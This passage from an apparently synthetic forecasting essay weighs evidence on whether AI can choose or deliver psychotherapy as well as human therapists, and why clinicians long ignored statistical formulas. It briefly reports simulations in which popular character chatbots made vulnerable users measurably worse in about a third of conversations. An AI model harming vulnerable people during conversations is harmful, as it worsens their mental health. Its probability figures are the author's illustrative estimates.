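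There may also be little to gain from using a formula to choose between treatments. Suppose that, out of 100 clients, 30 would improve with either of two treatments, 30 with neither, 20 only with the first and 20 only with the second. Each treatment would help 50 clients, and the choice would matter for 40. Choosing at random would help about 50 clients, and choosing perfectly would help 70. A formula that chose correctly for 60% of those 40 would help 54. To help 60, it would have to choose correctly for three quarters of them. A trial would need about 2,400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the four-point gain.

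The best direct evidence is a British trial that Delgadillo and colleagues published in 2022. An algorithm assigned people with depression either to start with guided self-help or to go straight to a full course of therapy. About 52% of them improved substantially, compared with 45% under the usual system, in which most people try the briefer treatment first. The seven-point difference would matter to a health service, though it counts as a tie by the ten-point standard. The trial also largely compared the algorithm with another rule, so it provides little evidence about how well therapists choose.

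These reasons lower the estimate from 46% to 20%. The chance that a machine would at least match therapists is much higher, perhaps 85%, because therapists don't see what would have happened with the other treatment either. If a machine beat therapists' own choices by seven points in a new trial, that would be a reason to at least double the 20%.

### Conducting the therapy

The 94% figure is a weak basis for forecasting how well AI will conduct therapy, because none of the 136 studies tested anything like it. Grove and Meehl thought a computer that advised therapists during a session was science fiction, but several trials have since tested computers as therapists.

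The best-known system is Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) calls its 210-person trial the most rigorous to date. The control group was on a waiting list (Xi, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*), so the trial did not compare Therabot with a human therapist. Therabot's users improved more than the people who were waiting. Users with depression had 51% fewer symptoms after four weeks, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Therapist Matches Human Care in Groundbreaking Mental Health Trial*, though some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway, because people tend to look for help when they feel at their worst.

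ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* reports a larger trial, of 995 distressed university students, that did include human therapists. After 12 weeks, the AI had reduced anxiety by 2.17 points more than group therapy and 2.15 points more than a waiting list. Group therapy was therefore no better than waiting, at least for anxiety, and beating it is much easier than beating a good individual therapist.

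In the same trial, students who felt a stronger bond with the AI also improved more, according to *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026). This could mean people can benefit from a relationship with a machine, or just that they bond with whatever seems to be helping them.

Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. It studied an internet course of CBT for social anxiety in which either a person or an AI gave participants feedback. It reports that anxiety fell almost as much with AI feedback as with human feedback, although participants had expected more from a human. The course already had a tested structure, so the AI did only part of a therapist's job.

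Older chatbots had smaller effects. One meta-analysis covered in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* pooled 18 trials from 2016 to 2024 and found improvements of 0.26 standard deviations for depression and 0.19 for anxiety. Most of the trials compared a chatbot with a book, some information or no treatment, so it is hard to accept the meta-analysis's conclusion that the effect on depression was similar to that of face-to-face therapy. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) describes a newer review that also found modest benefits for depression, in trials of doubtful quality.

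Experts have also graded AI therapy sessions, with mixed results. The Hemingway Report's *AI Outperforms Human Therapists in Text-Based CBT Delivery* describes a study by the company Limbic in which Limbic's AI scored higher than human CBT therapists in text-based sessions. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes other research in which chatbots showed a lot of empathy but struggled to adapt CBT techniques to the person.

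*Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, a study from September 2026, shows how little such grades can reveal about clients. It examines moments when the relationship between therapist and client comes under strain, such as when a client politely agrees to something while privately objecting. Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) wrote 21 short text conversations based on a manual that lists 14 signs of strain, and grouped the signs into six categories. Three language models identified the intended category every time, while 22 mental health experts, some of them trainees, did so in 73.4% of their answers. On identifying the exact sign, the models scored between 90.5% and 100%, and the experts scored 55.8%.

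The models agreed with the manual's labels, but the labels are not facts about a client. The intended answer for one conversation was "defensiveness", but all seven experts who read it chose "minimal response", so the intended answer may well be wrong. Experts who knew the manual's ideas well matched its categories 80.2% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the other experts, while years of experience made no clear difference. The test seems to have measured knowledge of the manual at least as much as skill with clients.

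The experts then rated the models' proposed next replies an average of 2.99 out of 5. They often complained that the models offered solutions too soon or assumed feelings the client had not expressed. The ratings don't prove that therapists would have done better, because nobody rated the experts' own replies. Lee and colleagues also found that the experts used a wider range of strategies than the models, but the experts could name several for each conversation, while the models had to choose one.

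None of this shows that AI matches a competent individual therapist over a full course of treatment, so the estimate for mild and moderate problems drops from 94% to 65%. It stays above half partly because the systems in trials published in 2025 and 2026 are already weaker than the best current models, and those available in 2030 will probably be much better. A trial in which the AI's clients were doing as well as human therapists' clients six months after treatment would justify raising the estimate to about 85%. If the AI's clients relapsed or left treatment sooner, the estimate should fall below half.

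Treating people with severe illness is different because a therapist may need to notice that someone has stopped eating or is hearing voices, and may have to arrange a hospital bed that evening. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* cites simulations in which 34.4% of conversations between vulnerable users and popular character-based chatbots made the users measurably worse. Because the users were simulated and the chatbots were not designed as therapists, the figure is weak evidence about a system like Therabot, but it still gives ethics committees good reason to be careful. A successful trial with severely ill patients, even one with a human supervisor, would raise the 20% forecast considerably.

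### Why better formulas went unused

Therapists may not use a machine even if it is better than they are. In *Survey on the Use of Clinical and Mechanical Prediction Methods* (2009), 98% of the clinical psychologists who replied used clinical judgment to make predictions and 31% used mechanical methods. By then, formulas had been predicting more accurately than clinicians for more than half a century. Only 183 of the 491 people surveyed replied, and those interested in formulas may have been more likely to reply, which would make the 31% too high.

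The most common reason the psychologists gave for not using formulas was that the approach was "conceptually misguided". Nothing in the survey reliably predicted who used formulas. However, the amount of discussion formulas had received in graduate courses helped explain nearly all the other links between the answers. Meijer and colleagues add that some answers were inconsistent, which suggests the psychologists did not fully understand what mechanical prediction was.

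This fits Meehl's view. In 1986 he listed ignorance, fear of unemployment and injured pride among the reasons for resistance, and ten years later he and Grove called poor education probably the biggest. They added that if 2 out of 20 social workers could write a court's reports using a formula, the other 18 had reason to worry about their jobs. Some clinicians were attached to their theories, others thought formulas dehumanised patients, and many people disliked the idea of a computer outdoing a human mind. Meehl had little patience with any of these reasons, and compared predicting without a formula to guessing the total for a heap of shopping at a supermarket checkout, which nobody does.

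Even Meehl's old critic Robert Holt came to accept his main point, agreeing in 1986 that clinicians who thought they could predict anything better than a well-programmed computer were foolish, and at times unethical.

Experiments have since found another reason. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model's or a person's forecasts of outcomes such as how well business students would do. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. The hospital in Ann Arbor had similarly given up Goldberg's rule because of its obvious errors.

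Later studies suggest that the distrust is less general. The same three researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore found that ordinary people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. National security professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made their answers less accurate. The people whom a formula might replace may therefore be the hardest to persuade.

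Meijer and colleagues think that letting users change a formula's final score would make the formula more popular, though it would make predictions less accurate. Allowing only small changes would limit the loss of accuracy, but it would also prevent the large, well-informed changes that helped sales planners. A better rule might allow any change as long as the expert writes down the reason and somebody later checks the results.

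Making a warning system compulsory doesn't seem to be enough to get therapists to act on it. De Jong and colleagues note that many countries require clinics to measure outcomes, but that even in trials up to half of clinicians did not use the feedback in their decisions. In one trial from 2011, a third of clinicians never opened a report. A reasonable guess, again as an illustration, is a 25% chance that most American therapists will regularly act on automated warnings by the end of 2030. That figure should rise if clinic records show that therapists usually open the warnings and change the treatment, but not if a new law requires clinics to collect questionnaires.

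Some reluctance to use AI is reasonable, since a therapist may want to keep a client's secrets out of a commercial chatbot however accurate it is. In *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals' Adoption*, 146 psychology staff in Britain's health service gave reasons for not using generative AI. Seventy mentioned ethical concerns, mainly about confidentiality and data protection, and 36 mentioned threats to their professional identity, including the loss of skills.

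Unlike the formulas, AI therapy can reach people without therapists' approval. Burgess's table was useless to a prisoner unless the parole board consulted it, but anyone with a phone can talk to a chatbot. Lee and colleagues observe that people increasingly use such systems without involving a clinician. Clients may therefore adopt AI therapists well before anyone has shown that they work as well as human ones, whereas formulas went unused for decades after the evidence favoured them.
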